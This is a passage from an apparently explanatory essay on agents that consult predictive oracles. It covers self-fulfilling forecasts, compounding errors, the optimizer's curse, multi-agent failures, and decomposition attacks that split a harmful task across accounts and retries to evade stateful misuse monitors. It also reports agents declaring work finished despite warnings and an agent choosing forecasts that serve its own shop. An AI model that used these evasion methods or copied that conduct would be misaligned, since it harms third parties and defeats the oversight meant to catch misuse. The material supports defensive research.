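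Developers can instead train the predictor without rewarding it for its influence. They hold the outcome probabilities fixed, find the best forecast for them, update the probabilities to account for that forecast's effect, and repeat. If this process converges, the final forecast matches the probabilities that result from making it, though it may predict an outcome people don't want.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is *p*, the true chance is *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 each match the true chance they produce. A small change in the forecast changes the true chance by a smaller amount near 0.1 and 0.9, but by about 1.2 times as much near 0.6. If each new forecast is set to the true chance produced by the last, forecasts that start at 0.59 therefore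 drift down to 0.1, and forecasts that start at 0.61 drift up to 0.9. An agent that published the first forecast could largely decide whether the bank survived, even though the final forecast would be honest either way.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends forecasting the outcome for each possible response. The traffic oracle would answer that a jam is certain if the vans take the motorway and impossible if they don't, which is correct whatever they do. The loop's questions about actions already have this form. Such forecasts work only if they affect the outcome solely through the action they specify. When a thousand agents consult the same oracle, a forecast that specifies one agent's action still depends on how the other 999 respond.

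Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be tested. In the full-disk example, the true chances of finishing the billing run were 0.2 for compressing logs, 0.5 for moving backups and 0.7 for deleting the archive. If the predictor reports all three honestly, the scaffold deletes the archive, and the expected squared error is 0.21. If it reports 0.1 for the last two, the scaffold compresses the logs, the expected squared error is only 0.16, and the two false forecasts are never tested.

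One of Boeken and colleagues' solutions ties the forecaster's score to the decision maker's success. For the shop, the oracle would be rewarded when the billing run finishes. That may produce correct forecasts, but it gives the oracle an incentive to advance the agent's goal, which the builders of a goal-free oracle wanted to avoid. Boeken and colleagues' other solution avoids this by scoring the forecast on an estimate of its distance from the probabilities it produced.

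### Choosing which consistent forecast to release

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the choice of forecast to the scaffold. Before releasing a forecast *q*, the scaffold queries the predictor for what the probability would be if it released *q*. The forecast is consistent if the answer is also *q*. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of releasing a forecast, so it has no incentive to prefer one consistent forecast over another. If there are several, the scaffold chooses by "explicit, audited criteria", such as the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If there are none, it can choose the forecast closest to the predictor's answer for that forecast.

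This works well for the bank. The scaffold finds 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, releases 0.1, and the run probably doesn't happen. For the company with an unread profit of 6, it can find 10.5 without first publishing a series of wrong forecasts. It helps less with the vans, because it would have to either publish a forecast that is certain to be wrong by at least 0.5 or publish none.

The method can also fail when two services forecast the same thing. Suppose a second service publishes its own forecast of the company's profit to another group of investors, who respond just as strongly. The profit is now 4.2 + 0.6*p* + 0.6*p*′, where *p*′ is the second forecast. If the second service forecasts 6, the first service's only consistent forecast is 19.5. The second then has to move to 39.75, and the first has to move again. The forecasts rise without limit, even though each scaffold follows its rule perfectly.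 The paper leaves the safety of several interacting predictors to future work.

The paper also leaves out scaffolds that are themselves agents, which raise the question of who audits the choice. It lists acceptable criteria, including calibration on fixed data and predicted harm, but doesn't name an auditor. An outsider can read a rule that people wrote into the scaffold, but a language model running the scaffold may write its own rule or decide which harms to ask about.

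A readable rule can still be a bad one. In the earlier supplier example, 0.05 and 1 were both consistent forecasts of a shortage, because the purchasing agent would buy everything if it expected a shortage. Suppose the agent's rule is to release whichever forecast makes its own shop least likely to run out. An auditor who works for the shop may approve this explicit rule, but it selects 1, so the agent buys all the stock and the supplier's other customers get nothing. The auditor would need to represent those customers too, since the choice harms them.

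The shop could keep the rule in code that the agent can't edit, record the rejected forecasts, and require a person's approval whenever two consistent forecasts lead to very different outcomes. This is reasonable because most questions probably have only one consistent answer, so a person would see only the rest. But to find those cases, the scaffold has to search for alternatives on every question. Testing every forecast from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 takes 101 queries, so the earlier loop's 8,000 queries would become 808,000. At ten a second, the run would take more than 22 hours instead of 13 minutes, which gives an operator who bought the agent for its speed a good reason to skip the search.

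## How chaining and searching magnify a predictor's errors

An agent can make a forecast wrong by acting on it, but most wrong answers come from the predictor's own mistakes. An agent asks more questions than a person would, so it encounters more of these mistakes. It also magnifies their effects by basing later questions on earlier answers and by acting on whichever plan scores highest.

### One answer as the premise of the next

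Suppose a predictor answers 99% of questions correctly, and a task needs 100 answers in a row, each relying on the ones before. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 100 answers are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal over a long run:

| Correct answers per step | Error-free runs of 10 steps | Of 100 steps | Of 200 steps |
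|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Checking changes these figures a lot. If a check catches half of the errors and the agent then finds the right answer, the error rate falls to 0.5% per step, and 61% of 100-step runs are error-free. A check that catches nine errors in ten raises that share to 90%. Some checks happen without extra work. For example, if the predictor wrongly answers that a file exists, the agent finds out when its next command fails.

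Correlated errors also raise the share of error-free runs. Suppose nine tasks in ten are familiar, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and the tenth is unfamiliar, with an error rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but about 81% of 100-step runs are error-free, because most of the errors fall in the few runs on unfamiliar tasks, nearly all of which fail.

But a second opinion is less useful when predictors' errors are correlated. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus to make agents reliable. If three independent predictors vote on each answer, the vote can be wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens about three times in 10,000. About 97% of 100-step runs would then be error-free. Three copies of one model are likely to share many of their mistakes, and if they shared all of them, the share of error-free runs would stay at 37%.

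An uncaught error can also make later correct answers useless. Suppose the online shop's predictor wrongly answers that the backup program is filling the disk. The scaffold adds this to the history, and the next twenty questions are about how to restrain the backup program. The predictor may answer all twenty correctly without bringing the billing run any closer to finishing.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real forecasting pipeline in which each model passed its work to the next, and the later stages converged on a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. This is a single case study, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is.

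### The plan that wins because its score is wrong

The same calculation applies when an agent asks 100 questions in parallel. Suppose it scores 100 plans and picks the one with the highest score, using a predictor that is right about 99% of plans but mistakenly gives the other 1% a nearly perfect score. The chance that none of the 100 plans has a mistaken score is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the agent picks a plan with a mistaken score.

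Smaller errors also matter. In *The optimizer's curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, so if all the options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error in its favour.

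For independent errors that follow a normal distribution, the size of the curse depends only on the number of plans. The last column below assumes that every plan has a 0.5 chance of success and that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Plans compared | Average error in the winner's score, in standard deviations | Winner's average score if the true chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
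| 10 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.82 |

When the plans differ in true value, the plan with the highest estimate is more likely to be the best one, and the curse weakens, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Suppose there are three plans, each better than the next by one standard deviation of the error. The original paper put the expected disappointment at 0.22 standard deviations, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raised it to 0.54 after finding a fault in their simulation. With gaps twice as large, it is 0.21.

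If all the plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing by its choice and is only too optimistic about the result. It makes worse choices when its predictor is more accurate about some plans than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One held 50 coins and was labelled accurately. The other nine each held 45 coins, but each of their labels showed 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest was 60. Anyone who trusted the labels would have picked that box and received 45 coins instead of 50. An agent that searches widely enough will tend to find the unfamiliar plans that its predictor scores least accurately, and some of those will have the highest scores.

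Searching also weakens a limit on harm. Suppose the shop's scaffold rejects any plan with a predicted chance of harm above 0.1. Suppose also that every plan's true chance of harm is 0.3, and that the predictor's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single plan gets past the limit about 2% of the time. With ten plans, there is a 21% chance that at least one gets past. With 1,000 plans, about 23 wrongly get past, and the scaffold carries out the one most likely to finish the billing run.

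### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with what was known beforehand. If plans of this kind have an average value of μ and really vary around it with standard deviation *s*, and the predictor's errors have standard deviation *e*, then for normal distributions

corrected score = μ + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (score − μ)

The fraction is close to 1 when the predictor is accurate and close to 0 when its scores are mostly noise. Suppose μ is 0.5 and *s* is 0.1. A familiar plan scores 0.63 with a typical error of 0.02, and an unfamiliar plan scores 0.77 with a typical error of 0.15. The corrected scores are about 0.62 and 0.58, so the familiar plan ranks higher. If the typical errors were the same for both plans, the correction would lower the scores but not change their order.

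The formula doesn't include the number of plans, so if μ, *s* and *e* are right, the corrected scores remain valid however many plans the agent considers. Some commenters on the LessWrong post asked where those numbers would come from, and one worried that the method might just hide old mistakes under new estimates. That complaint is fair when an agent faces an unfamiliar problem, but it is weaker when someone has recorded the predictor's past predictions and what actually happened.

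*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions, scored them on a set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other questions. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. These scores came from tests rather than a predictor, but choosing the highest score inflates it for the same reason.

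Hu and Tang could estimate the errors by comparing the candidates' answers question by question. In one check with 16 test questions, the winners' measured advantage over their rivals was off by 5.0 points on average, and shrinking the advantage reduced that error to at most 0.6. But when they used a similar correction to decide which rewrites to keep, it did no better over whole runs than keeping the best raw score. In their loops, then, the correction helped much more with estimating the winners' advantage than with choosing winners. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise argues that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to estimate the winner's value or to avoid picking an inferior option.

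A simpler remedy is for the agent to test its choice on evidence that played no part in making it, because a predictor that gets the same question again will probably repeat its mistake. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Researchers neglect this too. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) sampled 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 had estimated a policy's benefit with a method that is subject to the winner's curse.

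Averaging doesn't remove a predictor's bias. If the predictor overrates every plan equally, the agent still picks the right one. But *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that if the bias differs between options, choosing the highest score also favors the options the predictor overrates. It cites a result about reward models, which score a language model's answers. As developers chose the best from more and more answers, the score kept rising, while a more trusted measure of quality peaked and then fell.

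### When the agent writes the context

The asking agent also writes much of the text that accompanies its questions, including its plans, notes and summaries of tool results. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why this could matter. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would show, where the camera is the process that collected the model's training text from the world. Given the start of a document, the model infers what sort of situation would have produced it, then predicts how such a document continues.

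The predictor forecasts what the camera will show, not what is there, and this already causes trouble for planning. If the shop's scaffold recognises a finished billing run by the word "completed" in a log file, a plan that writes "completed" in the log will score highly even though the predictor has made no error. A wider search is more likely to find such a plan.

A good predictor may also recognise text written by an AI and predict what that AI would say next, whether or not it is true. Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a short article on the future of AI, and it ended the article with "This article was written by an AI writer." When the line about the author came at the start, the model gave a woman's name instead. They took this to suggest that, by the end, the model attributed the text to an AI, though they noted that its later training might have encouraged the answer.

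The problem will probably grow as AI improves, because AI will write more of the world's text and will be the most likely source of anything exceptionally good. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 must have been played by people, but one in 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer.

Ordinary carelessness is enough to cause harm. Suppose a predictor initially gives a 90% probability that a careful agent wrote the history and a 10% probability that a careless one did. The next note contains a blunder that careful agents make 1% of the time and careless agents 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the author is careless rises to 69%, and a second blunder raises it to 98%. A predictor that simply continues the document should then produce more blunders. Each error in the chain makes the next more likely, so the errors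 are not independent.

Hubinger and colleagues were more concerned about the predictor imitating a malign AI. If someone asks for a year's worth of research to appear overnight, the most likely explanation might be that a deceptive superintelligence wrote it. Feeding each answer back in as the start of the next question makes the situation less likely each time, so this explanation becomes more likely. They therefore recommend asking many separate questions in parallel, each about a fairly likely situation. This rules out most schemes that pass answers from one question to the next, and it made them pessimistic about using Christiano's amplification with predictive models.

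Separate questions carry a risk too. If each has an independent chance *p* of producing a malign AI's answer, the first such answer should come after about 1/*p* questions. If *p* is one in a thousand, the shop's 8,000 questions would produce about eight such answers. But if the predictor already assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to malign AIs being at work, either all the answers are affected or none are, and asking more questions adds no risk.

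It is unclear how much of this applies to the models inside today's agents. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether prediction was the best way to describe models trained further on human feedback. They expected developers to stop models from predicting their own output, since a model that did so would be useless, but saw no similar commercial pressure to stop models from predicting AI output in general. Training that rewards an agent for finishing its task probably makes it less likely to imitate careless text, because an agent that recovers from its mistakes finishes more often.

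A scaffold can reduce the risk by sending the predictor the original folder listing instead of the agent's summary, and by labelling who wrote each line. The Scientist AI proposal goes further and separates claims from facts in the training data.

### What fails in systems of several models

The largest catalogue of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, who collected 1,642 records from seven systems in which several language models work together. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings:

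| Heading | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | A model disobeys the task's specification |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | A model goes ahead without asking about something unclear |
| Checking of the work | 24% | A model approves a faulty result |

Few of these would count as a predictor giving a wrong answer. The largest group comes from how people set up the system. For an agent that asks questions, that setup is mostly the scaffold. The failure rates are from 2025 and probably overstate how often current systems fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to three models and found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash. It also found that failures in checking strongly predicted that the whole task would fail.

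Flash was also the executor in the ETH Zurich experiments on advice. Sowietzki and colleagues sorted their failed runs by main cause, using Cemri and colleagues' categories. On the software tasks, good advice changed why the executor failed:

| Rule for consulting the adviser | Failures caused mainly by poor checking | Failures caused mainly by ignoring advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 86% | – |
| The scaffold's own language model chooses | 83% | 0% |
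| At random | 68% | 16% |
| At the start, at the end and when stuck | 46% | 47% |
| ARIA's learned table | 34% | 58% |

The number of checking failures fell as well as their share, from 70 with random timing to 26 with ARIA. In most of the runs that still failed under ARIA, the executor had received relevant advice and hadn't acted on it. The language model that served as the adviser also assigned these causes. Human reviewers agreed with its labels for 35 of the 40 runs they checked, but for only seven of the ten from ARIA, so the 58% is approximate. They also found that whenever the adviser's last message in these runs warned that the work was off track, the executor declared the task finished without making a correction.

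How often the executor ignores advice depends on the kind of work. In customer service, it did so in fewer than 7% of cases. Across all the experiments, ignored input was the main cause of 17.3% of failures, compared with 1.9% in Cemri and colleagues' collection, where most systems had no stronger model to advise them.

A catalogue of failed runs leaves out the runs that a second model saved. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer catalogue, has the same gap because it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The best evidence on saved runs comes from ARIA's training, when the controller sometimes consulted the adviser at random, so the researchers could compare similar moments with and without advice. When the software work showed no errors and the executor hadn't yet consulted anyone, consulting the adviser just before delivery raised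 the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points. The uncertainty is wide, from 15 to 85 points, but even 15 points is a large gain from one question. When the executor had already received advice, the gain was 24 points.

Cemri and colleagues also found that explicit checkers help, and checking the result against the task's overall aim raised one system's success by 15.6%. A second model can catch ordinary errors if it checks the finished work and the first model acts on its corrections. It helps less if it has only the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that the backup program filled the disk, a checker reading that history has no more evidence against the claim than the predictor had. To catch the mistake, it would need to see which program wrote the files.

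A scaffold could address ignored advice by withholding the work until the executor has answered the adviser's objection. That might prevent many of ARIA's remaining failures. It would also give the adviser some control over what gets done, even when the adviser is wrong, and Robinson and colleagues found that agents already follow bad advice too readily. The scaffold could avoid this by requiring the executor to run a test that would settle the objection, rather than to agree with it.

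## Harmless answers that add up to a harmful result

A perfect predictor would make none of these errors, but an agent could still combine its correct answers into something harmful. Suppose an office assistant may give the average salary of any group of at least four people, but never one person's salary. An agent asks it for three averages:

| Group | People | Average salary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
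| Whole company | 10 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Sales | 5 | 46,000 | 230,000 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 53,000 | 212,000 |

Only the accountant works in neither sales nor the warehouse, so the accountant must earn 500,000 − 230,000 − 212,000 = 58,000. Every answer follows the rule, and working out the salary takes all three. A check that estimated the harm of each answer separately would pass them all.

The assistant receives only fragments of the task, while the agent knows the purpose, keeps the earlier answers and combines them. This can cause harm even when the agent isn't hiding anything. In the full-disk example, a careless agent might ask which folder is largest, whether any running program uses it, and how to delete a folder. All three answers are correct and harmless to read, but an agent that acts on them together deletes the invoices. The low-bandwidth oracle had the same weakness, since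 two entries from a list of safe answers could be dangerous together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose capabilities A and B together are enough for C, which is forbidden. If one agent has only A and another has only B, they can reach C together, though neither can alone. The example needs just three capabilities and one rule that requires two of them at once. If every rule required only a single capability, the pair could reach nothing that one of them couldn't already reach alone. Testing each component separately therefore can't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

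### Measuring joint leakage

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure what a set of answers reveals. If *p* is the asker's belief in the correct forbidden answer before the questions and *p*′ is the belief afterwards, the leakage is

*p*′ × log(*p*′ / *p*)

Suppose the agent initially thinks the accountant is equally likely to be in any of 16 pay grades. The three averages raise the probability of the right grade from 1/16 to 1, so with logarithms to base 2 the leakage is 4 bits. Multiplying by *p*′ gives more weight to beliefs that end up strong. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first counts as about 2.85 bits and the second as about 0.03.

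Limiting the leakage of each answer limits the total only under certain conditions. If a filter that ignores earlier answers keeps the expected leakage of each one below ε, Glukhov and colleagues proved that the expected leakage of *k* answers is at most

*k*ε + (a term for how much the answers depend on each other once the secret is known)

If the answers are independent in that sense, the extra term is zero, so three answers leaking at most 0.1 bits each can leak at most 0.3 bits together. The salary answers are not independent, because anyone who knows the accountant's salary can calculate the company average from the sales and warehouse averages. Each average alone may reveal very little about the accountant, in which case almost all of the 4 bits come from the extra term.

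One filter they describe returns the real answer with probability *t* and a blank otherwise. If the worst possible answer would leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, *t* has to be 0.05. The filter then removes 95% of the model's usefulness on every question it covers, even for honest users. Other filters may remove less, but they also proved that any filter with this kind of guarantee limits what honest users can learn, most of all those whose questions are close to the forbidden one.

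Database researchers ran into the same problem earlier, when they found that removing names from records didn't protect people because a combination of other details could still identify them. Their remedy, differential privacy, adds controlled noise to the data or the answers. If the office assistant adds an independent random error of about 1,000 to each average, all three remain useful. But the errors in the totals are about 10,000, 5,000 and 4,000, so the agent's estimate of the accountant's salary is typically off by about 12,000.

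An agent could ask each question a hundred times and average the answers, which would reduce that error to about 1,200. So the assistant also has to limit the number of questions or give the same noisy answer every time. Noise works much better for statistics than for instructions, because a command with a small random error is usually useless.

### Tests with pairs of models

Several studies have tested whether a weaker model without safeguards can complete harmful tasks with help from a stronger model that refuses them. An early study, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), found that two models, now long out of date, together succeeded 43% of the time on a task that neither completed more than about 3% of the time alone. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), agents asked the questions themselves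 while retrying security exercises they had failed alone. With answers from GPT-5.5, one agent completed 8 of its 14 exercises, and a smaller agent from the same model family completed 2 of its 21.

The two agents had different sets of exercises, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the ETH Zurich results on ordinary work, where the executor's skill limited what it could do with good advice.

### Monitors with a memory

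*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing stateless monitors, which judge each request alone, with stateful ones, which judge it together with earlier requests. The benchmark needed questions that a weak model can't answer, so that a strong model's help would matter, and that a well-guarded strong model refuses, so that there would be something for a monitor to catch. Only about 1% of the 4,800 candidate questions met both conditions.

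A monitor's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On single requests that formed part of a harmful task, a standard safety classifier had an AUC of 0.60, and training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76.

Giving the monitor memory by showing it a user's most recent requests works badly for a busy agent, because ordinary requests soon push the important ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained classifier, which had 8 billion parameters. Memory apparently helps most when the monitor is capable enough to work out how the requests are related,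 so current models might do better than either.

Mixing in many harmless requests still raised the rate of false alarms considerably. The method also assumes that the service can trace all of a user's requests to one account. In the large cyberattack of 2025, the attackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic identified it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this across accounts while the requests are still arriving:

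1. An ordinary monitor scores the new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and uses them to place it in a group with similar requests from all users.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together.
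4. That model allows or refuses the new request.

The new monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic, because only rare cases reach the language model. In a simulation with ten ordinary conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81 to 87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4 to 3.1% of ordinary conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% with a similar refusal rate. With a hundred ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, with refusals in about 1.5% of ordinary conversations.

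That is a real improvement, but most services probably have far more harmless traffic than the simulation did. If there were one attack for every 10,000 ordinary conversations and the last set of rates still held, the monitor would interrupt about 220 ordinary conversations for each attack it caught.

### Two worlds that look the same

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses services that don't know which accounts belong together or have no account information. It trains a model to represent requests similarly when they serve the same hidden purpose, even if their topics differ. A second model, not trained on this task, keeps the system from treating ordinary users with a shared interest as one attacker. On the researchers' own data, TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful purposes, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of requests.

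Four months later, the lead author, Bowen Sun, and a mostly different team proved a limit on all such systems in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares two worlds that look identical to the service. For example, three accounts each ask the salary assistant for one of the three averages. In one world, the accounts belong to three managers who are checking their budgets and never share the answers. In the other, a single agent controls all three accounts and combines the answers. The accounts, wording, order and timing are the same in both worlds.

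A monitor that receives the same input makes the same decisions, so if it allows all three answers in the first world, it also allows them in the second, where the agent learns the accountant's salary. A monitor that makes random choices is equally likely to allow them in both. No monitor of requests alone can distinguish the worlds, because they differ only in what happens to the answers after they leave the service. More computing power doesn't help. Neither does examining the model's draft answers or internal activity, because these derive from the same requests and so are the same in both worlds.

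A monitor can still refuse requests in both worlds, and the proof shows what that costs. Suppose that, besides the agent's own requests, 20 honest accounts ask for the company average, eight for the sales average and three for the warehouse average, and nothing distinguishes them from the agent. The agent needs all three averages, so the cheapest defence is to refuse the warehouse average. To be certain of stopping the agent, the monitor has to refuse all four requests for it, three of which are honest. If it refuses only *B* honest requests on average, the agent succeeds with a probability of at least

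1 − *B*/3

Refusing an average of 1.5 honest requests therefore stops the agent only half the time. If no honest users wanted the warehouse average, refusing it would not turn any of them away, so monitoring works best when at least one necessary piece has few legitimate uses.

The team tested this on 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code those tasks needed. When every honest request came from a new account, a monitor had to refuse 17.5% of the honest requests to prevent every attack. By the formula, if the monitor may refuse only 1% of them, the attack succeeds about 94% of the time on at least one task, even against an ideal monitor.

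### When monitoring works

The result is much better when the assistant can recognise honest users. If the same payroll clerk asks for the warehouse average every month, the assistant can answer the clerk and refuse a new account that asks for it. In the programming tests, where honest requests for each piece came from one familiar account, this rule stopped every attack that made a single attempt and refused only about 0.8% of honest requests. However, it also refuses honest newcomers, because their accounts look just like an attacker's new account.

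Retries undo most of this. Suppose an agent needs three pieces and each request has a 50% chance of getting through. With one attempt per piece, it gets all three 12.5% of the time. With up to five attempts per piece, it gets all three (1 − 0.5⁵)³, or about 91%, of the time. In the favourable case with familiar accounts, if the monitor may refuse only 1% of honest requests, the attack success rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. An agent can also learn from each refusal which requests get through, while the monitor gets no feedback on whether the refusal was justified.

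Sun and colleagues then tested practical monitors, which could refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They also tested an ideal record of exactly which piece each answer supplies. These are the results for single attempts by an attacker using new accounts:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeed | Honest requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
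| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact record of the pieces, kept for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Exact record of the pieces, kept for all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact record, plus knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Even with perfect understanding of the requests, a defense had to either miss every attack or refuse more than a fifth of honest requests. Knowing who would combine the answers removed this problem completely. At the settings chosen to stay within the limits, neither TwinGate nor an adapted version of the monitor that groups requests across accounts blocked any attacks. The new test deliberately included many honest users who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted, so this doesn't contradict their earlier results.

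The test is hard, perhaps harder than real life. The tasks were synthetic, and no public data show how often honest users ask for the same pieces as attackers. When the researchers included only one honest request for each attack request, one monitor within the limits held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% with up to five attempts.

The proof also matters much less for the shop's careless agent than for a hostile one. The shop's agent has one account and no reason to open more, so a monitor that stores the account's requests can connect the three questions about the folder. The monitor would have to check for danger to the shop's records, though, because the agent has no bad intentions to detect.

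### What false refusals cost

Even if a monitor refuses no more than 0.5% of unrelated requests, an agent that sends 8,000 questions in one run could still get about 40 refusals, any of which might stop its task. A person can explain or complain after an unfair refusal, but an agent is more likely to retry, which makes it look more like an attacker, or to switch to a service with a weaker monitor.

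An alarm can also come too early. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) marked the part of each harmful record between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. An earlier alarm interrupts someone before the agent has done anything harmful, and a later one can't prevent the harm. The researchers allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless records, far more than the limits in the other study.

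Under that allowance, a monitor that read only the current message caught 78% of harmful tasks that a user had split into parts, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96%. But the second monitor's first alarm came within the marked stretch in only 17% of cases, mostly because it came too early. Asking the monitor to judge what the agent was doing, based on the same conversation, raised this to 43%, and the best monitor reached 50%.

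The researchers also made versions of the harmful records in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have caused harm. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these records. A service using such a monitor would interrupt many users whose requests the agent was about to decline anyway.

### Evidence from outside the requests

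Sun and colleagues list several ways around their proof. Each either adds information missing from the requests or limits what the asker can do with the answers.

Reliable identity makes new accounts hard to get. A service can require payment or a verified credential, or wait until an account has built up a reputation before answering its sensitive questions. Each of these requirements shuts out some honest people. People who identify themselves also lose privacy, although some credentials can prove that a person has only one account without revealing who they are. A service also can't tell what an agent has learned from other services. If the agent gets two averages from the office assistant and the third from a competitor's, neither company has a record of all three.

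Authorization limits which answers each account can get. The assistant might give the sales average only to the sales manager, the warehouse average only to the warehouse manager and the company average only to the owner. No single account could then collect all three. This takes little effort to set up and works well, but it fails if someone gives one agent access to all three accounts, for example to prepare the annual budget.

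Controlling how answers are used may be the strongest option, because the service can't otherwise observe that step. The assistant could do the budget calculation itself and return only whether the wage bill is within budget, instead of handing over three averages. For code, the service could run the program in a closed environment and release only the permitted result. Users would then have less information to combine. But the service would be acting as well as answering, so it would no longer be purely an oracle, and somebody would have to decide which results are safe to release.

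Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a service keep a history of what each answer contributed and check whether the next one would complete something dangerous. It could then withhold the answer, give less detail, ask for more context or pass the case to a person. They admit this is difficult because legitimate engineers also gather technical detail step by step. They think combining evidence across sessions would at least make attacks harder by requiring more accounts and coordination.

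### Showing the oracle the whole record

A more direct remedy is to show the oracle the asker's whole record instead of one question, much as Anthropic's advisor tool passes on the full transcript. This restores some of what a human user contributed. The salary assistant could find the first two averages in the record and refuse to give the third, and an adviser with the shop's transcript could suggest opening the "archive" folder before deleting it.

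Giving a monitor more text does not always help it detect harm. Brown and colleagues tested the monitor that groups requests across accounts and found that it flagged harmful requests more often as related evidence accumulated from other sessions. Evidence from earlier in the same conversation also helped at first, but the benefit levelled off after a few thousand tokens. The content of the record matters too. Anthropic's monitor flagged almost none of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's mistaken reasoning, so the oracle should get the agent's instructions, actions and tool results, but its explanations should be left out or at least clearly labelled.

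The agent must not be able to edit this record. Otherwise a hostile agent can delete the first two averages before asking for the third, and the oracle will again judge only part of the history. A careless agent can cause a similar problem by leaving something important out of its summary of a long history. So a separate program has to log each action and result as it happens. It can also store with every entry a short code calculated from all the earlier entries, so that the codes no longer match if somebody alters or removes a line. If the service keeps a copy of the latest code, the agent's owner can't replace the whole log without being detected either.

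Such a record has practical drawbacks. A shop's log may contain customers' names and addresses, which the shop would have to send to the company that runs the oracle. Long records also take more computing power to process, and if they are shortened, someone other than the agent must again choose what to leave out.

Protecting a log against editing also doesn't make it complete. The log can prove that nobody removed a line, but the agent may still have acted elsewhere. A company can come close to a complete log for its own agents by blocking every route to the outside except the one the log covers. A public service can't do this for a stranger's agent, which may present a complete, unaltered record from one account while using another to ask for the third average.

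## The Scientist AI safety case and where it stops

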